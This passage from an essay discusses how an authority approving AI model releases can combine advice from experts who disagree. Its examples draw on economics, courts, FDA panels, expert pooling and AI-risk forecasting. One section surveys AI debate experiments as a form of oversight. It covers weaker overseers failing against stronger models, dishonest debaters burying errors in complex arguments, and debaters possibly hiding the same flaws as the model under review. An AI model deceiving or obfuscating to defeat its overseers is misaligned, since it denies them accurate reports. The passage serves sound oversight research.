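In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed what a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who wants a particular decision and who knows the facts but cannot prove them. They showed that the more the adviser's interests differ from the decision-maker's, the vaguer the advice must be to be believable.

For example, suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. The commissioner wants restrictions that match the danger, while the developer's expert wants them 10 points milder. If she believed any number he gave, he would say 60 when the truth was 70. Knowing this, she would add 10 to his number, so he would subtract more, and soon she would learn nothing from an exact number.

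He can still be believed if he only says whether the danger is above or below 70. She would then set restrictions at 85 or 35, the middle of the range he reports. When the danger is exactly 70, he wants restrictions of 60, which is equally far from 85 and 35. He prefers 85 when the danger is higher than that and 35 when it is lower, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted restrictions only 5 points milder than she does, he could believably use three categories instead of two. If he wanted them at least 25 points milder, nothing he said would help her.

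An adviser is much more useful when he can prove what he knows. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competing parties can bring out the facts even when each shows only the evidence that helps it. Suppose the developer ran ten tests, and a rival company also has the results. The developer submits the eight reassuring results and the rival submits the two alarming ones, so the commissioner sees all ten. If only the developer had the results, she could still assume the worst about any it withheld, but she would need to know that it had run ten tests.

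Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that two advocates can also be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator. Suppose one search might find evidence that the model is dangerous, and another might find evidence that it is safe. Each search takes $10,000 of work and has a one-in-four chance of success. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the commissioner stays undecided. She can't see how hard anyone works, so she can pay only for results.

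An advocate who gets a bonus only when the decision goes his way needs about $53,000 to make his search worthwhile. He wins the bonus about 19 percent of the time, so he costs the decision-maker $10,000 on average, and two advocates cost $20,000. A neutral investigator would get a bonus whenever the evidence settled the matter either way. He has a reason to skip one of the two searches, because he would get no bonus if both succeeded. The decision-maker would have to offer a bonus of $80,000 to get him to do both, which comes to $30,000 on average.

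In practice, neutral experts also care about their reputations and about doing good work, so the difference may be smaller. A commissioner should not pay advisers according to what she decides. But companies and campaign groups already gain or lose from her decisions, so she can sometimes get their effort without paying for it.

The most important assumption in the two models of competing parties is that both sides can get evidence, which is usually false before an AI model's release. Amazon could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it, but nobody outside the commissioner's hypothetical developer can test its new model unless the developer or the law allows it. If the company has all the records and its critic has none, the outcome of their debate will mostly reflect that difference in access.

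Milgrom and Roberts's result also requires somebody to prefer the right decision whenever the authority is about to make a wrong one. Even the developer's closest competitor may prefer a lenient precedent, because it will soon want approval for a similar model. The people an attack would kill don't know they would be its victims and have not hired anyone to represent them.

Some claims are also much easier to demonstrate than their opposites. An expert who has broken a safeguard can do it again in front of the commissioner, but no demonstration can prove that nobody will ever break it. The developer's case for a safeguard will therefore always depend partly on how hard its testers tried to break it.

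The commissioner can fix part of this by giving two of her advisers full access to the model and records and asking them to build the best case against approval. The developer would build the best case for it. Her other advisers should stay neutral, and the report should identify who was arguing a side so that nobody mistakes an assigned argument for a sincere opinion.

### Why judges rarely appoint their own experts

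A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint another. In American federal courts, Rule 706 governs these appointments. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares that the judge sets. They can still call their own experts, and the judge may let the jury know which expert the court appointed.

Judges seldom use this power. In 1988 the research arm of the federal courts surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Cecil and Willging reported in *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993) that only 86 of the 431, or 20 percent, had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and just over half of those had done so only once. Yet 87 percent of the judges who answered another question thought such experts could be helpful in at least some cases. The researchers then asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and many gave more than one reason.

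| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---:|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| The parties, not the judge, should present the evidence | 39 |
| It is hard to find a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| It is hard to arrange payment | 14 |
| Judges notice the need too late | 13 |
| Judges don't know the procedure well | 11 |

Most of these reasons would not apply to the commissioner. Every application she gets is technical, so she can hire advisers in advance and pay them from a fixed budget. She also has no opposing parties whose role she might take over. But neutral experts are hard to find for her too, and probably harder to find in AI than in most of the fields these judges dealt with.

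The practice was still unusual 20 years after the report. In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013), the economist Gregory Sidak, whom Judge Richard Posner appointed as a neutral expert on damages, described it as a rarely used solution.

One judge in the survey gave another reason for caution: "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." The survey results partly support this. Of the 58 cases in which judges could compare the outcome with the neutral expert's advice, they said the outcome was inconsistent with it in only two. In one mass claim about working conditions, a court-appointed doctor examined every worker, and the jury followed the doctor's finding on each one, whichever side it favored.

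But when a judge agrees with an expert, that doesn't prove the judge deferred. The experts may have been right, and 21 judges said other evidence had also mattered, sometimes more. A neutral expert can also find new evidence instead of just giving another opinion. In one case, excellent experts disagreed bitterly about whether a planned school for disabled children would stand on an earthquake fault. The judge reopened the case after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead.

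Downes objects that a single neutral expert hides disagreement that a judge needs to see. In one case he discusses, two experts examined the same X-ray to find out whether a surgeon had left radioactive material in a patient's lungs. One said the material was obviously there, and the other saw only normal variation. If the court had appointed only one, its choice of expert would have decided the case, and the judge might never have known that another expert would have disagreed.

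### The breast-implant panel

A court can reduce this danger by appointing several experts. The best-documented example began in the 1990s, when women across the United States sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the implants had caused lupus and other diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. More than 27,000 federal cases went to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama for preparation before trial. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) follows the work of the experts he appointed.

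One of the manufacturers had suggested a national panel in 1994, and Pointer had refused. In 1996 the women's lawyers asked for one, largely because they feared that judges in several states would appoint their own. The manufacturers objected. Pointer agreed to the panel and wrote that he wasn't sure whether the companies opposed it or were only pretending to.

Six people helped Pointer find the experts: a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist who had also studied law, and three doctors. They sold their shares in the 20 or so companies involved and paid the tax on the sales. They looked for active researchers, preferably full professors, who could explain things to laypeople and work in a group. They ruled out anyone who had studied the effects of the implants, because they might already have taken a position. In August and September 1996 Pointer appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist,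 a toxicologist and a rheumatologist (a specialist in diseases of the joints and connective tissue).

Pointer asked the panel how far, and with what limitations, existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen these diseases. The panel was to review published work, not do new experiments, examine patients or decide whether any particular woman deserved money. He also asked whether other qualified people could disagree with the panel and still be considered responsible by their colleagues. That question would be useful to any authority because it makes a panel separate its own opinion from the range of reasonable opinions.

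The experts reported in November 1998, each writing one chapter. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The toxicologist concluded that most of the animal research showed no effect on how common or severe autoimmune disease was. The immunologist thought many of the studies were badly designed and found no sign in the rest that silicone disturbed the immune system as a whole. The rheumatologist noted that many of the women's complaints were common among people without implants, and found no pattern of symptoms specific to silicone.

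Later reviews by independent scientists reached similar conclusions, which is better evidence for the method than the participants' satisfaction would be. The report also seems to have encouraged settlements. Pointer had the experts' testimony filmed over eight days so courts across the country could use it.

The process took about three years and cost around $1 million, plus more than $1 million for the experts' lawyers. The experts were surprised that they would have to answer questions under oath and hand over their private notes, even though the judge's order had said they would testify.

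Shortly before the filming, the women's lawyers discovered that one panel member had asked a manufacturer for money to support a medical conference on another subject. They asked Pointer to remove this expert and withdraw the report. He refused because he thought the expert's work was unbiased and his own instructions had been unclear. But he let the lawyers ask about the request at length, and he said afterward that he should have put the conflict-of-interest rules in writing.

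One of the women's lawyers also complained that Pointer had told the experts to apply the standard of proof used in their own fields. Scientists usually want strong evidence before they say that one thing causes another, while a civil court asks only whether the causal link is more likely than not. So a panel could correctly report that science had not established a link, and a jury could mistake this for proof that a link was unlikely. The commissioner should ask her panel how probable a danger is, not whether anyone has established it.

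Judge Robert Jones in Oregon used a faster method for about 70 similar cases. In 1996 he appointed four scientists to advise him on whether the women's experts were reliable enough for a jury to hear. Finding them was awkward because most of Oregon's rheumatologists had ruled themselves out by endorsing a newspaper article that said implants did not cause these diseases, and because the man who recruited the advisers was the judge's cousin. But the process took about four months and cost $76,000.

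The epidemiologist advising Jones thought that the women's epidemiologists had generally used sound scientific reasoning, but Jones still excluded their testimony because he found it unreliable on other grounds.

An AI commissioner couldn't wait three years for a panel, and might find even four months difficult with a competitor close behind. She also couldn't copy the panel's task, because the breast-implant experts had a large published literature to review and hers would have to run or repeat tests themselves. And she couldn't exclude everyone who had studied the product. An immunologist can judge implant research very well without having worked on implants, but an expert on AI safeguards has usually learned the job by attacking products like the one under review.

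### Experts who testify together

Australian courts and tribunals developed joint expert sessions, which lawyers often call "hot tubs". Edmond traces the basic technique to experiments in the 1970s. Downes used it in a dispute over whether zoos in Melbourne and Sydney could import eight Asian elephants. Of the 16 experts, some had spent their careers with zoo animals and others with wild animals. A lawyer in the case described their views as highly polarized.

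Before the hearing, the experts met to write down what they agreed and disagreed about. At the hearing, each one summarized her position on the disputed points, then commented on the others' evidence and asked them questions. Tribunal members could interrupt with their own questions, and the lawyers asked theirs at the end. Up to four experts spoke in the same session, and all 16 finished within four days.

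Two of the experts, an animal welfare officer and the head of a zoo association, were in different parts of Britain and could meet only by telephone, but they still produced several pages of agreed and disputed points. They agreed about the uses and limits of two reports on elephants, but disagreed about the benefits of importing and breeding the animals. A lay decision-maker may find that list more useful than the hearing, because it shows her how small the real dispute is.

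The tribunal studied the method in nearly 50 cases and published the results in 2005. It recorded statistics and collected the opinions of tribunal members, lawyers and experts. Downes reports that the method was generally effective and that most people liked it, even the lawyers. But the tribunal had selected the cases, so the method might work less well in others, and Downes led the tribunal that ran the study.

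England tried joint sessions in Manchester from 2010 and wrote them into its court rules in 2013. The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) drew on interviews and three surveys. Fourteen judges, 33 lawyers and 51 expert witnesses answered the surveys, which mainly targeted people who had already used joint sessions. Some respondents answered from experience in other countries or in private arbitration.

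Fosler and Swan, two lawyers who summarized the results, say that every judge and 94 percent of practitioners thought joint sessions helped the court. Another lawyer's summary, *Hot-tubbing* (Elliott), found little evidence that the sessions had reduced costs, which was one of the reasons for introducing them. According to HSF Kramer's *New provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017), the committee that writes England's civil court rules then adopted a number of the council's recommendations. Support was similar in Australia, where *Concurrent Evidence Survey* (Stone, Davitt and colleagues, 2021) found that over 85 percent of respondents considered the method useful. Their main concern was how courts carried it out.

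Individual cases suggest that joint sessions can save a lot of time. An English family judge heard three experts in four hours, rather than the two days he might have expected. An Australian dispute about the boundaries of a wine region took five weeks instead of an estimated six months. Both estimates of time saved rely on guesses about how long the usual method would have taken. A Scottish trial about a collapsed water tunnel included three joint sessions and still lasted 87 days.

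The surveys show that people like joint sessions, but a judge who finds the evidence easier to follow may still believe the wrong expert. Edmond accepts that joint sessions probably improve communication, but he doubts that they make experts less partisan, since an expert who sits beside her opponent still has the same beliefs and the same client. If lawyers can't control the discussion, they may also choose experts they can rely on never to concede anything.

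Edmond also worries about experts meeting in private. Three brain surgeons discussing a colleague's mistake may share an interest in protecting their profession. Once they have signed a joint statement, others will find it hard to reopen the facts they agreed on. Similarly, two AI specialists who both depend on access to AI companies' models might agree to leave out a problem that would embarrass the whole industry.

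English procedure gives some protection against this. The experts write separate reports and exchange them before they meet, so a judge can see whether one of them has changed her mind. The joint statement must give reasons for any remaining disagreement. David Grant, a judge who helped with the council's review, called this statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case". The commissioner could also require anyone who drops a concern during the meeting to explain why.

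Joint sessions are hard to run. The council noted that they are more common in private arbitration than in court, and suggested that one reason may be that arbitrators are sometimes technical specialists who can lead the questioning. The commissioner can't do that alone, but her statistician could prepare the questions and sit beside her, provided he is not one of the experts in the dispute.

Suppose the microbiologist and the developer's biologist meet to go over the raw results of the abandoned test. They agree that the instructions for one step were wrong and that both groups received the same ones. They disagree about why the volunteers with the model did better. The developer's biologist thinks the model happened to correct that mistake, which would mean little outside this test. The microbiologist thinks the model helped with the other steps too. The commissioner still can't say who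 is right, but she can order a new test with corrected instructions.

### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, wanted to use opposing experts to settle public arguments about technology. In 1967 he proposed what became known as the *science court*. Scientists on each side of a dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighboring fields with no stake in the result. They would publish findings of fact and leave the policy to elected officials.

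A presidential advisory group published a plan for a trial run of the science court in 1976, but the federal government never carried it out. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota, Rudy Perpich, offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line. The farmers and the power companies couldn't agree on the terms. The farmers were worried about their health, but they were also angry about giving up land for a line that would mostly serve other people, a grievance that no finding of fact could have settled.

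Critics made a broader version of the same objection. They doubted that anyone could separate facts from values as neatly as Kantrowitz wanted, and feared the public would treat the court's findings as final even when the evidence was weak. Some also thought a contest would push scientists toward extreme positions.

The nearest thing to a real science court was a board of three scientists that the US Food and Drug Administration convened in 1980 to consider the sweetener aspartame. The board advised against allowing it until further animal studies tested whether it caused brain tumors. Even with the board's formal judgment, the agency's new head, Arthur Hayes, still had to resolve the technical dispute. He disagreed with the board's reading of the evidence and approved aspartame the following year.

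The commissioner is in a better position than Kantrowitz's court would have been. She has a legal mandate to make the value judgments, so her experts don't need to pretend that their findings settle the matter. She can also ask them about one model instead of a whole technology.

### Debates between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a person who knows less than either system. The researchers hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. A commissioner might want to use such a debate to search test records too long for any adviser to read.

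Many of the early experiments used reading tests. Judges had to answer a question about a story they could not see, after hearing from debaters who had read it. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that written arguments for the competing answers did not make human judges more accurate. But in a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, which used people as debaters and let them argue at greater length, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

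In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue for different answers to questions about a story. Human judges got 88 percent of the answers right, up from 60 percent without any help, and AI judges weaker than the debaters improved from 48 to 76 percent. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. This gave the judges some of the proof that Milgrom and Roberts's model requires.

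Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried debate on a wider range of questions, including mathematics and programming, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate generally worked better than a single adviser told to argue for a randomly chosen answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could give the judge facts from a text it had not seen. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was weaker at reasoning.

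In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on human judges who already had strong opinions about COVID-19, including some who were skeptical about the disease. When the judges assessed claims about COVID-19, debate between two AI systems improved their accuracy by about 10 percent overall compared with a single AI adviser. The improvement was about 15 percent for judges with mainstream views but only about 5 percent for the skeptics. This suggests that debate helps least when a judge begins with a mistaken view.

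Other results from 2025 are less encouraging. Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. The gap between the systems, on a chess-style rating scale, was one at which the stronger player would normally win about ten games in eleven. The overseer succeeded about 52 percent of the time in the debate game and less than 14 percent of the time in the other three. Even debate failed almost half the time, so no authority should rely on it to approve a dangerous model.

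Pradyumna Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen asked AI debaters how likely they thought they were to win. The debaters' average estimate rose from about 73 percent at the start to about 83 percent at the end, although only one side in each debate could win. A commissioner who relied on these estimates would have learned almost nothing about which debater was right.

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent knows there must be a mistake but can't find it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after human debaters had used the tactic on physics questions. A 2,000-page application could have a similar effect, whether or not the developer meant to deceive anyone.

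Most of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, whereas nobody knows the answer to the commissioner's main question. The AI systems in them were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. If the debaters are versions of the model she is assessing, or share its training, they may also share its blind spots or have a reason to hide the same thing. She could still use them to search the records if they must support each claim with evidence a person can check. For example, if an AI debater says that the developer stopped another test early, it should have to identify the log entry so that one of her advisers can read it.

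## Combining the views of experts who disagree

While the commissioner waits for the new test, she asks her five original advisers for a working estimate. Without consulting the others, each writes down the chance that releasing the model would lead within a year to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

| Adviser | Estimate |
|---|---:|
| Researcher on past weapons programs | 0.1% |
| Specialist in measuring AI abilities | 0.2% |
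| Statistician | 0.5% |
| Specialist in breaking safeguards | 2% |
| Microbiologist | 5% |

The highest estimate is 50 times the lowest. Suppose the commissioner has already announced that she will not accept a risk above 1 percent. Three of her advisers gave estimates below that limit and two gave estimates above it.

### Three pooling rules

*Pooling* means combining several experts' probabilities into one by a stated rule. The simplest rule is the mean, (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*, which here gives 1.56 percent. Taking the mean amounts to assuming that one adviser has the right probability and that the commissioner has no idea which. High estimates dominate the mean. The microbiologist's 5 percent makes up almost two-thirds of the sum, and if she had said 10 percent, the mean would have risen to 2.56 percent.

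The median is the middle estimate when the estimates are put in order, or halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of them. Here it is 0.5 percent. Using the median makes sense if an estimate far from the others is more likely to be a mistake than an insight. No single adviser can shift it much by exaggerating, but the commissioner would also get 0.5 percent if the microbiologist had noticed something terrible and said 50 percent.

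Statisticians often prefer the geometric mean of the odds. An event's odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*). To pool *n* estimates, one multiplies their odds together, takes the *n*th root, *O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and converts the result back to a probability, *O*/(1 + *O*). This method gives a pooled estimate of about 0.64 percent for the five advisers.

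This rule assumes that ratios are the right measure of disagreement, so that moving from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is about as big a step as moving from 1 percent to 10 percent. One advantage is that if a test result doubles every adviser's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds, so the commissioner can pool before or after the advisers learn the result and get the same answer. But a single very low estimate can greatly reduce the pooled one. If the researcher on weapons programs had said 0.001 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the pooled estimate would have dropped to about 0.25 percent, while the mean would barely have changed. If any adviser had said zero, the pooled estimate would have been zero.

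With a limit of 1 percent, the commissioner would refuse the model under the first rule and approve it under the other two. She should therefore choose the rule before she sees the estimates. If she has no reason to trust one adviser over another and cares about the expected number of deaths, she should use the mean, because averaging each adviser's expected deaths gives the same answer as using the mean probability.

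None of these rules can give a result outside the range of the estimates, and that limit is a mistake when advisers have different evidence. Suppose two advisers start at 5 percent, and each runs a different test with a reassuring result that cuts the odds to a fifth. Each adviser's estimate is now about 1 percent, so any average of the two is also about 1 percent. Someone who knew both results would estimate about 0.2 percent. Advisers should therefore share their evidence before pooling their estimates.

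### Why more advisers may add little

Adding advisers helps because their errors partly cancel out, but errors that they share do not cancel. The statisticians Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out in 1985 how much this matters. Suppose that *n* experts are equally accurate on average, and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the experts' average, a measure of how far it tends to miss, is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one expert. For *m* independent experts it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal shows that the panel is worth

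*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. Nine experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8.

| Experts on the panel | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.2 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

A panel of experts with a correlation of *r* can never be worth more than 1/*r* independent experts, however large it is. Five advisers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5, so the commissioner would do better to find advisers with different data and training than to hire more of the same kind. Nobody can measure *r* for catastrophes that have not happened, but she can ask each adviser where they learned the subject and which test results they relied on.

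### Voting in turn and voting together

Advisers who start with different evidence can still share an error if they copy each other. The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees are useful for studying this because the agency changed how they vote. Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, giving their reasons as they did. In 1999, when a committee voted on the painkiller later sold as Vioxx, the first doctor asked to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have voted simultaneously by electronic button and explained their votes afterward.

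Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analyzed 10,466 of these votes. Committees were unanimous on 48 percent of questions under the old procedure and 29 percent under the new one. Members might have agreed because they had seen the same data, so the two economists built a statistical model that used the exact order of the votes to separate such agreement from copying. They estimated that about half the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9 percent of votes under the old procedure were *herd votes*, in which a member voted against her own judgment because of earlier votes.

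The estimated likelihood of being influenced was 55 percent for temporary members and 38 percent for regular ones. If an AI authority convenes new advisers for each case, they may also be more easily influenced. Nobody can observe how a member would have voted without that influence, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how members think.

Simultaneous voting may have a larger effect on the discussion before the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of transcripts from 563 committee meetings between 1999 and 2016, argues that members have more reason to question their colleagues during the discussion if they must vote without seeing how the others voted. After the switch to simultaneous voting in 2007, members directed more of their questions to each other by name and shared the speaking time more equally. The words in each discussion, as measured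 by software, also ranged more widely in meaning, and this accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimous votes.

The committees' advice may have improved too. Of the drugs that committees recommended and the agency approved, 6 of the 70 reviewed under the old procedure later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of the 145 reviewed under the new one. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the agency's most serious kind, 14 of the 43 reviewed under the old procedure later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed under the new one. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they hadn't become stricter.

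The evidence that simultaneous voting led to safer drugs is weaker than it appears from these figures. Every committee changed its procedure on the same day, so the researchers had no comparison group, and the agency was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. Newer drugs had also been on the market for less time, so fewer of their problems could have appeared. When the researchers corrected for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. But simultaneous voting takes almost no extra effort and prevents false unanimity, which matters because the agency follows unanimous advice even more often than divided advice.

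Voting by secret button doesn't remove every influence on how members vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of the agency's heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member disagreed with the majority. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. One explanation is that the early speakers won over the others. The commissioner could change the speaking order for each question and have everyone write down an estimate before anybody speaks.

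She should also ask her advisers for probabilities instead of votes. If they voted on whether the risk exceeds 1 percent, the result would be 3 to 2 that it does not. A vote is also a pooling rule, because a majority vote among an odd number of voters always gives the same answer as comparing their median estimate with the limit. But it doesn't show how far above the limit the minority's estimates are.

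### Delphi rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without its social pressure. Experts answer a question privately and give their reasons. An organizer then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, with names removed. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much.

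In an early experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American weapons production by a given amount. The highest answer was 100 times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest in the last.

Such convergence doesn't always mean the estimates have become more accurate. An expert who sees that everyone else gave a lower number may lower hers because she has learned something, or because she is tired of explaining her answer. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups did better than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two, and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. Many of the studies tested students on questions with known answers, so they are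 weaker evidence of how specialists would do on new problems.

The reasons advisers give in a Delphi round are more valuable to the commissioner than the convergence of their estimates. An adviser who changes her mind should explain why, as in a joint expert session. If she can't, the commissioner should keep her first number in the record beside the second.

### Weighting experts by test scores

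Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a way of giving more weight to experts who are better at judging their own uncertainty. Along with the real questions, each expert answers about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. Each answer consists of a low, a middle and a high number. The true value should have a 5 percent chance of being below the low number, a 5 percent chance of being above the high number, and an equal chance of being above or below the middle number.

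The organizers then calculate two scores for each expert. *Calibration* is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would by bad luck alone miss the expected pattern by at least as much as this expert did. *Information* measures how narrow the ranges are. The expert's weight is calibration × information, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff.

Suppose two advisers each answer ten questions. For the first, one true value falls below her low number, four between her low and middle numbers, and five between her middle and high numbers. Her calibration score is about 0.68. The second is overconfident. Three true values fall below his low numbers, three above his high numbers, and two in each of the middle ranges, so his score is about 0.0018. Before the organizers take information into account, the first adviser has almost 400 times the second's weight. His narrower ranges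 would narrow that gap, but usually not by much. In practice, one or two experts on a panel often get nearly all the weight.

Volcanologists have used the method since the 1990s to advise the government of Montserrat, a Caribbean island with an active volcano. The main evidence for the method comes from the test questions, because the answers to the real questions may not be known for decades. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies. When they tested the weights on the same questions used to calculate them, weighted panels did better than equally weighted ones in 32 studies. This comparison is biased in the method's favor, so they also calculated the weights from 80 percent of the test questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted panels still had the better combined score for calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies.

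Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since their calibration was on average only about three-quarters as good as the equally weighted panels'. An authority worried about disasters may not want to trade calibration for precision.

Clemen was also skeptical. In 2008 he reexamined 14 earlier studies, leaving out one test question at a time and predicting its answer with weights based on the others. He found no significant advantage for weighting. Cooke objected that this check is unfair, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it worst. Colson and Cooke's later check reduces that problem, but it isn't independent of Cooke, and it still measures only how well performance on some test questions predicts performance on others.

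The commissioner could use short-term predictions about safeguards and laboratory tests as her test questions, but an adviser who makes those predictions well may not be good at estimating the chance of a mass killing.

### The earthquake procedure

American nuclear regulators needed a way to use expert disagreement they couldn't resolve. In the 1980s two large studies estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the eastern United States, one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and one for the power industry. The studies' median estimates were fairly close, but their means were far apart. Much of the gap between the means came from the estimates of one of the five ground-shaking specialists in the regulator's study.

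The regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry's research institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which reported in 1997. The committee blamed the gap between the studies' results more on how the studies had used their experts than on the mathematics. Its procedure aims to represent the "center, body, and range" of the views that informed specialists would hold if they had all studied the same evidence. It does not try to make the experts agree.

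The more demanding versions of the procedure give people different jobs. *Proponents* defend a particular theory. *Evaluators* have to set aside their own favorites and judge how much weight each defensible theory deserves. Separate reviewers watch from the beginning so they can object while there is still time to fix a mistake.

The work usually takes three workshops. At the first, the participants identify the questions that matter most to the result and the data they need. At the second, proponents present rival theories and challenge each other. The evaluators then assign provisional weights to the theories. At the third workshop, they see how much each choice affects the result and reconsider their choices. The final product is a *logic tree*, a branching diagram that gives a weight to every theory.

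In the commissioner's case, one branch might be that most attackers fail because they lack laboratory skill, and another that they fail because they can't get the materials. Suppose the evaluators give the first branch a weight of 0.3 and a 4 percent chance of an attack, and the second a weight of 0.7 and a 0.2 percent chance. The weighted mean is 1.34 percent, and 1.2 points of that come from the first branch. The commissioner learns what the disagreement is about and how large it is.

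After the Fukushima disaster, the regulator told nuclear plants in the western United States to use one of the demanding versions when they reassessed their earthquake risk. But these versions take years and cost millions of dollars. A Swiss study of this type, completed in 2004, produced such high and uncertain estimates that the plants' owners paid for a second study. Also, nobody can check the result against the opinions of an imaginary community, and evaluators, unlike Cooke's experts, do not have to prove their skill on test questions.

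An AI authority can copy the division of jobs without holding years of workshops. The two advisers the commissioner asked to build the case against approval are proponents, so they should not also decide how much weight that case deserves.

### How far apart experts on AI risk are

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has run the largest experiments on disagreement about AI risk. In a 2022 tournament it brought together specialists in various threats to humanity and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting events over a year or two. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants exchanged arguments for months, and the institute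 paid some bonuses for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

The specialists were not a random sample of their fields, and half of them dropped out before the end. About 42 percent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People in that movement have long worried about extinction from AI. If they share an error, adding more of them to a panel would not correct it.

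In spring 2023 the institute tried harder, recruiting 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes their eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The typical skeptic worked for 80 hours and the typical worried participant for 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

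Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant in 2045. When the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the estimates were much closer, at 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the worried group.

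In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the requirement of identical starting assumptions is doubtful in practice. These groups did not meet it, since the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and the worried participants started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived.

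Other scientists who have worked with their opponents report more changes of belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed participants in such projects. About 34 percent said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and the rest found it hard to say. These participants could usually test their dispute with an experiment, which isn't possible for disputes about the year 2100.

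More recent estimates are just as far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a panel of experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, and contrasts this with a 25 percent estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The estimates may not be about the same event, because Amodei spoke of things going "really, really badly", which could cover much more than a defined catastrophe. Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, is skeptical of such figures. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he quotes an Anthropic safety researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent, and he suggests that people who find the question too complicated just make up a number.

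Harford's complaint is a good reason not to rely on a number alone, but an authority that refuses to hear any numbers still has to act on some idea of the risk. The authority would do better to ask how the experts reached their numbers.

### How the forecasts have turned out

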